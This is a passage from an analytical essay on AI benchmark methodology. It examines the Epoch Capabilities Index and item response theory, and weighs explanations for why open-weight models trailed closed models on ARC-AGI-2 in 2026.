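The averages differ by less than three points, but Kimi K3 leads by 6.5 points on the older set and trails by almost 12 on the newer one. With 120 tasks, the 12-point difference is about 1.9 standard errors, so it isn't conclusive on its own.

An average can also rise while an important weakness gets worse. Kimi K3 scored 13 points higher than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, on Artificial Analysis's index. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, accuracy rose from 33% to 46% between the two models, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%.

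### Fitting one ability to many tests

A plain average is fair only if every model takes the same tests, which rarely happens. Statisticians in education solved a similar problem with item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In its version, model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

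$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give its formula as

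$$\mathrm{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

As an invented example, take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per index point:

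| Model's index | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 145 | 27% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 155 | 73% |
| 165 | 95% |
| 170 | 98% |

A five-point improvement raises the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the range and by only three at the top.

The fitting works as follows:

1. Collect benchmark scores and drop any model with fewer than four.
2. Set every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
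3. Adjust all these numbers together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.
4. Fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the numbers mean nothing until someone chooses reference points.

Last, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link those two models' benchmarks.

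The formula allows for compression by predicting similar scores for strong models on easy tests. But if every strong model scores about 98% on a test, a wide range of abilities fits those scores almost equally well, so harder tests are needed to separate the models.

### What a single ability discards

The ECI gives each model a single ability score. As long as the slopes are positive, a model with a higher index has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The formula therefore can't represent the pattern in CAISI's table, where DeepSeek leads in mathematics and Claude leads on puzzles. Such a pattern counts as error and is left out of the index.

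*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, found the same problem when placing people on the scale. Most people do well on abstract puzzles and score near chance on GPQA-style science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking can reproduce both results, so the post uses four abilities instead of one.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability isn't a single number, but defend treating it as one because the assumption is simple and works fairly well. The fitted formula explains about 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

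Some of the remaining variation is shared by models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. The paper also cites an analysis by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, who found that two factors explain most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. One is roughly general ability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", is a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

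The mix of benchmarks affects the index too. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers hadn't changed. Epoch AI also points out that a model that is excellent in one field may have a low index.

If a model were especially weak on unfamiliar problems, a single number would hide it. If most of a model's scores come from familiar tests, a few low scores on unfamiliar ones lower its index only slightly.

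### Epoch AI's lag of four months

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

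For each day, the institute takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and refits the index. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leading model in at least 5% of these refits.

That rule favors open-weight models, since a model can count as having caught up while probably still being worse. Noisy data also shortens the measured lag by making it harder to establish that the closed model was better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated index to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

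The two rules may give different results for Kimi K2.5. Its index is 148.2 (confidence interval 145.1 to 154.6), and GPT-5's is 150.0 (146.4 to 157.6). Kimi K2.5 had not caught up with GPT-5 under the stricter rule, but the intervals overlap so much that it may have under the generous one. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, passed GPT-5 under either rule in April 2026 with an index of 151.6, more than eight months after GPT-5's release.

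Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the lag. One reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* also found longer lags on private tests, and CAISI's overall rating puts the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones. The other reason is that leading closed developers sometimes don't release their most capable models, so the index doesn't include them.

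These estimates are not directly comparable. CAISI compares countries, while Epoch AI compares open-weight with closed models. They also use different tests and different definitions of catching up. Changing only the definition added two months to Epoch AI's figure, so part of the difference between four months and eight may come from the definitions rather than the models.

### Matching models on the index

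An index of general capability such as the ECI discards information, but it can help test whether open-weight models are brittle. Their low ARC-AGI-2 scores in March 2026 could reflect a particular weakness on unfamiliar problems, or they could be normal for models of their general capability. If open-weight models do have a particular weakness, they should score lower on ARC-AGI-2 than closed models with the same ECI. This comparison measures a form of effective robustness, using the index in place of a single familiar test.

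The table combines Epoch AI's index values with ARC-AGI-2 scores. The scores for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. Grok 4's score comes from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, which reports ARC Prize's results.

| Model | Access | Released | ECI | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
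| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | January 2026 | 148.2 | 12% |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 147.4 | About 16% |
| o3 (high) | Closed | April 2025 | 147.3 | 6.5% |
| o4-mini (high) | Closed | April 2025 | 146.9 | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | June 2025 | 146.7 | 3.8% |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | February 2026 | 146.6 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4% |

The three open-weight models and the four closed ones each have an average index of 147.1. On ARC-AGI-2, the open-weight models average 7.0% and the closed ones 8.1%, a difference of little more than one task in a set of 120. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, so chance could easily produce it.

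Closed models of the same general standard did about as badly on the puzzles. ARC Prize described their mid-2025 scores as "common and complete failure" and concluded that the leading reasoning systems shared the same limitations. By March 2026, newer closed models scored much higher, so similarly low scores from open-weight models looked like a weakness specific to open-weight models.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, is another close match for DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's table, with an overall rating of 749 against DeepSeek's 800. It averages 84.8% on the first six tests, three points below DeepSeek. It scores 32% on the hacking challenges, the same as DeepSeek, and 41% on PortBench, where DeepSeek scored 44%. A closed model can evidently also score high on familiar tests and low on harder ones. CAISI couldn't give GPT-5.4 mini an ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems, so the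 two models can't be compared on those puzzles.

### How far the match can be trusted

Scores near zero are as compressed as scores near 100%, which limits what the ECI comparison can detect. If brittleness had halved the open-weight models' odds of success, their expected average would have been about 4% instead of 8%. The comparison could just about detect an effect of that size, but would probably miss a smaller one.

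The index also predicts ARC-AGI-2 scores only loosely. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same index, 149.9 and 150.0, but ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and The Decoder gives 9.9% for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 would look very weak on these puzzles if matched with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out only two months earlier, but slightly strong if matched with GPT-5.

Fitting a line through more closed models makes the result less dependent on any one match. Twelve have both an index and an ARC-AGI-2 score: the four in the table, Claude Opus 4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The line relates the logarithm of each model's odds on ARC-AGI-2 to its index. It gives the following expected scores for the open-weight models:

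| Model | Expected from 12 closed models | Expected without Claude Opus 4 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 6% | 4% |

When the line is fitted to all twelve closed models, the open-weight models score two to four points below it. Much of that shortfall depends on Claude Opus 4, which has the lowest index of the twelve, 143.4, but scored 8.6% on the puzzles. Without it, Kimi K2.5 is slightly above the line and the other two open-weight models are slightly below. The closed models typically miss the line by a factor of two in odds, and the open-weight models are about as close or closer. The open-weight models may have a small weakness specific to these puzzles, but it is far smaller than the gap of March 2026.

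The line also shows that a modest difference in general capability can produce a huge difference in scores on this test. Each extra index point goes with about 40% higher odds, so Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points multiplies the odds by about 15. That would raise a model at 12%, like Kimi K2.5, to about 67%. We would therefore expect most of the 73-point gap between Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Deep Think from general capability. However, developers may have trained the newer closed models on similar puzzles, which would make the line steeper than general capability alone.

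The comparison is also partly circular. A September 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML among the 59 benchmarks used to calculate the index. The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used in late 2025 included ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML but not ARC-AGI-2. It is unclear whether ARC-AGI-2 had been added by May 2026, when Epoch AI published the values used here.

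If the index had included ARC-AGI-2, a low score on the puzzles would have lowered a model's index, and the comparison would have matched the model with weaker closed models. That would have hidden part of any weakness specific to the puzzles. Suppose a model has eight equally weighted benchmark scores, and its ARC-AGI-2 score alone suggests an index 8 points lower than the other seven do. Including the puzzles would then lower its index by one point. Leaving them out would raise its expected ARC-AGI-2 score from, for example, 9% to 12%.

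Training to public tests would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because it would raise an open-weight model's index and so match the model with stronger closed ones. The two biases could partly cancel, but nobody has measured either in these data. Epoch AI publishes the code for the index, so the first bias is easy to check by refitting the index without the ARC tests and matching the models again. Checking the second would require an index built only from private tests, and few models have scores on enough of those.

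## Explanations for the open-weight gap

The major open-weight models of early 2026 scored about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as closed models with the same general capability. An explanation of the gap therefore has to account for why open-weight models lag in general, and why Ihle's lag study found a longer delay on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). There are six main candidate explanations, and several could be true at once.

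### Training towards public tests

Open-weight developers may train harder for the public benchmarks, or take less care to remove benchmark questions from their training data. Either would raise a model's scores on familiar tests and make its ARC-AGI-2 score look surprisingly low by comparison. Benchmark questions are difficult to remove because a filter that searches for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations.

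Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on some tests outside the standard set. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. On the general index, the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed by an average of four months. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, similarly argues that Artificial Analysis's index probably misrepresents the true frontier, and that open models probably haven't come closer to it than ever. It expects open-weight models to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. That would make their results uneven across tests even if nobody trained models to do well on a particular test.

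The matched comparison limits how much training to public tests can have inflated the open-weight models' index in March. Large inflation should have left them well below closed models with the same index, but they averaged 7.0% on ARC-AGI-2 against the closed models' 8.1%. Each index point goes with about 40% higher odds of solving a puzzle, so this shortfall corresponds to about half a point of inflation, though chance variation means the true figure could be nearly three. Under Epoch AI's stricter rule, a gap of 8 points went with a lag of six months, so three points would correspond to about two months. Inflated scores therefore explain at most part of the extra lag on private tests, unless other biases in the comparison masked a larger effect.

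The GSM1k study found such inflation mainly in small models from 2024. Repeating it with current models would be the best check. If scores dropped more on the new questions for open-weight models than for equally strong closed ones, training to the test would be the likely cause, since a shortage of computing power would lower scores on the old and new questions alike.

### Less training compute

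Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common approximation is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 30 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about $5.4\times10^{24}$ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The table sets that estimate beside others from the same dataset.

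| Model | Access | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's confidence | Index | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | $4.2\times10^{24}$ | Likely | 146.5 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | $5.8\times10^{24}$ | Likely | 148.2 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | $6.6\times10^{25}$ | Speculative | 150.0 | 9.9% |
| Grok 4 | Closed | $5.0\times10^{26}$ | Speculative | 147.4 | About 16% |

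If the speculative figures are right, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 used about 86 times as much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of an AI company's compute goes into experiments, so a company that can afford more of it can find better training methods as well as train larger models.

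But compute predicts individual scores poorly. Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on the puzzles than GPT-5, and it has a higher index than Grok 4. It came out almost six months after GPT-5, so better methods could have made up for much of the missing compute. A shortage of compute may therefore mainly delay when open-weight models reach a given score.

Specialised systems need even less compute. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2025 competition, NVARC used a model of at most 4 billion parameters and scored 24%, twice Kimi K2.5's score. Plenty of compute also doesn't guarantee a high score. Meta is one of the world's largest buyers of AI hardware, but its Muse Spark Open, which appears to be open-weight, scored 57.5% on ARC Prize's list in October 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 72.9% a month earlier.

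If compute is the main cause of the gap, small closed models should lag much as open-weight ones do, and an open-weight model trained with as much compute as the leading closed ones should not lag. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, scored 61.3% on the puzzles in October, which fits the first prediction. Testing the second requires compute figures for the newest models, which developers rarely publish.

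### Learning from closed models' outputs

A developer can question a stronger model and train its own model on the answers. People usually call this distillation, although the term originally had a narrower meaning, in which the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigns to other possible answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers in this way. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that one actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times in an attempt to copy its reasoning.

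Distillation could widen the gap on unfamiliar tests because the student model is trained only on the teacher's answers to a limited set of questions. If most of those questions concern mathematics, science and code, the student may do well in those areas but learn little that helps with other tasks. Closed services also tend to hide the model's private reasoning, so a student may learn the teacher's conclusions but not the reasoning behind them.

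The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs DeepSeek used to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI gives their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
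| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student's odds of a correct answer are about a third of its teacher's on all three tests, so by this measure the skill transferred fairly evenly. The student seems to have kept nearly all of the teacher's skill on MATH and lost much of it on the other two tests, but much of that contrast arises because the same ratio of odds produces a smaller gap between scores when they are near 100%.

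Epoch AI estimates that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach a given GPQA-Diamond score, but multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. It finds that difference suspicious and warns that distilled models may be better at particular benchmarks than in general.

Neither comparison includes an unfamiliar task, so the claim that distillation transfers general skill poorly remains a conjecture. A direct experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's answers and the other by trial and error, until both scored the same on a familiar test. If the distilled copy then did worse on puzzles or games that neither had practised, distillation would be the likely cause. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error to reason well across many environments.

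Distillation also narrows the gap by making up for missing compute. Suppose a developer has a tenth of its rival's compute, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If distillation is worth a factor $d$ in compute, the delay in years is

$$t=\frac{\log(10/d)}{\log 3}$$

Without distillation, $d=1$ and the delay is about 2.1 years. If distillation has the same effect as five times the compute, $d=5$ and the delay falls to about 7.6 months. These inputs are illustrative, but Epoch AI guesses, on what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation is equivalent to having several times the compute. Open-weight models might be much further behind without distillation.

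### Reasoning effort

A model that writes less before answering has fewer chances to test a rule and correct it. If open-weight models reason less, or if testers run them at lower settings, they could fail puzzles that they are able to solve. ARC Prize tested Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 at three settings each:

| Model | Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Low | 65.7% | 12.4% |
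| Kimi K3 | High | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Maximum | 89.0% | 61.4% |

Going from low to maximum effort raised Kimi K3's score by 48 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 29 on ARC-AGI-1. The odds of a correct answer rose about elevenfold on ARC-AGI-2 and ninefold on ARC-AGI-1. Extra reasoning therefore helped almost as much on the older, more familiar puzzles, and the point gain was larger on ARC-AGI-2 mostly because the low-effort score there left more room for improvement. A tester who ran Kimi K3 only at low effort would have seen a respectable score on ARC-AGI-1 and a very poor one on ARC-AGI-2, and might have called the model brittle.

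Two companies can use the same effort label for very different amounts of reasoning. With both models set to low effort, DeepSeek's solved almost four times as many of the newer puzzles as Kimi K3, so comparing different companies' models at "low effort" means little.

The reasoning setting does not explain the July gap, because Kimi K3 scored 60.4% at its maximum setting, while GPT-5.6 had already reached 92.5%. Moving from high to maximum raised Kimi K3's score by only five points, which suggests that more reasoning would not have added another 32. The cause of the March gap is less clear, because Kimi K2.5 and the other models of that month may have stopped reasoning too early. Plotting each model's score against the amount of text it generated would help to test this. An open-weight model was reasoning too little if its curve keeps climbing towards the closed models' scores, but it lacks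 something else if the curve levels off far below them.

### Hosting faults and harnesses

Anyone can run an open-weight model, and some people run it badly. A hosting company may store the parameters with less precision to save memory, format the prompt incorrectly or cut off long answers. Moonshot AI has published a tool for checking outside hosts, and its Kimi K2.5 announcement recommends using the company's own service to reproduce its results.

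Hosting matters less for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it runs an open model through another company's service only when the model's creator doesn't offer one. It also gives models no tools or harness on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hardware and checked the set-up, but still found that the model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 points. Hosting problems are more likely to affect private tests that rely on outside hosts, such as WeirdML.

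Failed requests can lower closed models' scores too. When Moonshot AI tested GPT-5.2 on image problems, about 10% of its requests produced no answer after three retries. The company counted these failures as errors and noted that GPT-5.2's true performance was probably better.

Harnesses are a more serious concern on ARC-AGI-3. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, V4 Flash 0731 keeps its full reasoning history between rounds when it uses tools, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 discarded it. If DeepSeek's later Flash models work the same way, the Standard harness would remove reasoning history they normally keep, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra avoided this problem because it used the Provider Adapter.

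Moonshot AI ran into a similar mismatch on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models work in a computer's command line. The company had to switch off Kimi K2.5's thinking mode because the model's way of managing its memory didn't work with the benchmark's standard software.

Testing the leading open-weight models with both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses would separate this cause from the others. If their scores rose sharply with a harness that preserves their reasoning, that would mean the published scores understate their ability. If they still scored below 10%, the main cause would be weaknesses in the models themselves.

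### Practice and leaks on the closed side

Closed developers may have raised their scores by training on ARC-like puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores in the documents that accompanied their models in 2025, which gave them a reason to train for the test. All four mainly sell closed models. If they trained on such puzzles and open-weight developers didn't, part of the gap would come from that training.

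Two results from Nvidia show how much such preparation can matter. According to Nvidia, its competition team, NVARC, moved the heavy reasoning into preparing the training data. The team broke puzzles down into concepts, used a series of increasingly strong open-weight models to generate new puzzles, and trained a small model on the results. That model then adapted itself to each test puzzle and scored 24%. Almost a year later, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a general-purpose Nvidia model, scored 1.9%. The two systems ran under different rules and on different hidden sets, but the gap in scores is far too large for the choice of puzzles to explain.

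It is harder to tell how much the leading closed models gained from practice. Chollet and colleagues believe that it helped, but they can't measure the effect.

The semi-private puzzles could also have leaked from the outside services that receive them during tests, although ARC Prize requires those services to agree not to keep any data. ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI companies but says donors get no special access to the hidden sets.

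A careless leak would be of limited use, because the service receives the demonstrations and the test grid but not the answer. Someone who kept the puzzles on purpose could have people solve them. The median human attempt in ARC Prize's study took 2.3 minutes, so a few people could work through all 120 puzzles in a day. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

Open-weight developers have had much the same opportunity as closed developers to see the test puzzles. Leakage is therefore a risk with both. ARC Prize tests open-weight models through their developers' own services where such services exist, so the puzzles also pass through Moonshot AI's and DeepSeek's servers. Between June and November 2026, ARC Prize listed four DeepSeek models and five entries from OpenAI, though closed developers had more exposure in 2025.

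ARC Prize could distinguish practice from leakage by writing a fresh set of puzzles in the same style and testing open-weight and closed models on it on the same day. If leaks had helped the closed models, their scores would fall more than the open-weight models' scores, but they would keep their lead if it came from practice on similar puzzles. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols would show how far that lead depends on the usual format. This change lowered GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 by about 14 points, but a comparison would require the same test on an equally capable open-weight model.

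### The catch-up of 2026 as a test

The open-weight record on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 12% in March to 78.1% in October. Neither a fixed fault in the measurement nor a permanent inability of open-weight models to infer new rules can explain that rise.

Percentage points make the rise from 12% to 78.1% look more surprising than it is. It multiplies the odds by about 26, which corresponds to just under ten points on Epoch AI's index. At the pace implied by Epoch's stricter rule, closed models would need about seven months to gain that much. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 came out almost nine months apart, so ordinary progress in general capability would have been enough to produce the rise. This calculation assumes that the link between the index and the puzzles, which was fitted to closed models, isn't itself a product of puzzle practice.

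Larger training runs were probably not essential. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that V4 Flash 0731 scored 50 on its index, up from 40 for the previous V4 Flash, which has the same size and architecture. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* attributes the improvement to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so by the usual approximation it would need more than 70 trillion training tokens to use as much compute as Kimi K2.5. It scored 61.4% on the puzzles, five times Kimi K2.5's result. The approximation doesn't fully count the compute a model uses to generate and learn from its own attempts, so the total may be higher.

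Fine-tuning could have included distillation, ARC-like puzzles or general training in longer reasoning, any of which can raise scores within months. Thinking Machines' models improved just as quickly, from 40.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for Inkling Small at the end of July to 81.7% for Inkling 2 Small in early November. The odds of solving a puzzle rose almost sevenfold on ARC-AGI-2 and about fivefold on ARC-AGI-1, so the improvement wasn't confined to the newer set.

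Disclosing the training data could narrow down the explanations. Nvidia has described NVARC's synthetic puzzles in detail. Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K2.5 mentions no ARC-like data, but it doesn't list the training data, and K2.5 came before the catch-up. The models that matter most are Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small, and ARC Prize's results give their scores but not their training data.

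The task results make simple memorisation unlikely. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 solved 72 of the 120 public puzzles, or 60%, and scored 61.4% on the semi-private ones. Like Kimi K3, it gained nothing from the public puzzles and their answers being online. These results cannot rule out training on newly generated puzzles, which would not raise the public score above the semi-private one.

SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives a broader explanation, in which the gap moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with a new way to train models, then others work out the method, copy it and close the gap. SemiAnalysis distinguishes eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks through many actions). This would explain why the gap was narrowing on the grid puzzles just as a new one opened on the games.

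Copying takes time even when the method is obvious. Epoch AI points out that a new training run may take around three months, and that academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. If the usual private-test lag of 8 to 10 months holds, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the games, in the Standard harness, between May and July 2027. A much longer delay would suggest that doing well on the games requires something open-weight developers can't easily copy.

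### How well supported each explanation is

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports each one as a cause of the ARC-AGI-2 gap in March 2026. It lists practice and leaks separately because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Explanation | ARC-AGI-2 gap, March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 gap, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute and later use of new methods | Strong | Moderate |
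| Closed developers' practice on similar tasks | Moderate | Possible, with no direct evidence |
| Less reasoning per problem | Moderate | Unknown |
| Training towards public tests | Weak | Weak |
| Distillation that transfers general skill poorly | Untested | Untested |
| Hosting faults and harnesses | Weak | Moderate, for harnesses |
| Leaked semi-private tasks | Weak | Weak |

Compute and late copying share the top row because they are hard to separate. A company with less compute runs fewer experiments, finds fewer new methods and has to wait for others to show what works. Support for both is strong because they would produce a lag in general capability, and general capability alone predicts most of the March gap. The size of compute's own contribution is uncertain because compute estimates for the leading closed models are speculative.

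Training towards public tests ranks low as a cause of poor puzzle scores, but there is better evidence that it makes open-weight models look closer to proprietary models on public tests than on private ones. Private tests also differ in subject and difficulty, which could explain some of that difference.

The hardest causes to separate are practice on ARC-like puzzles and better general reasoning. Both would raise public and semi-private scores together and could work through fine-tuning, and a developer could copy either from a rival within months. A developer might also distil solutions to ARC-like puzzles from a closed model, combining two of the explanations in one training run. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't show which of these happened. An open-weight developer could test this by training the same model with and without grid puzzles, then publish both results.
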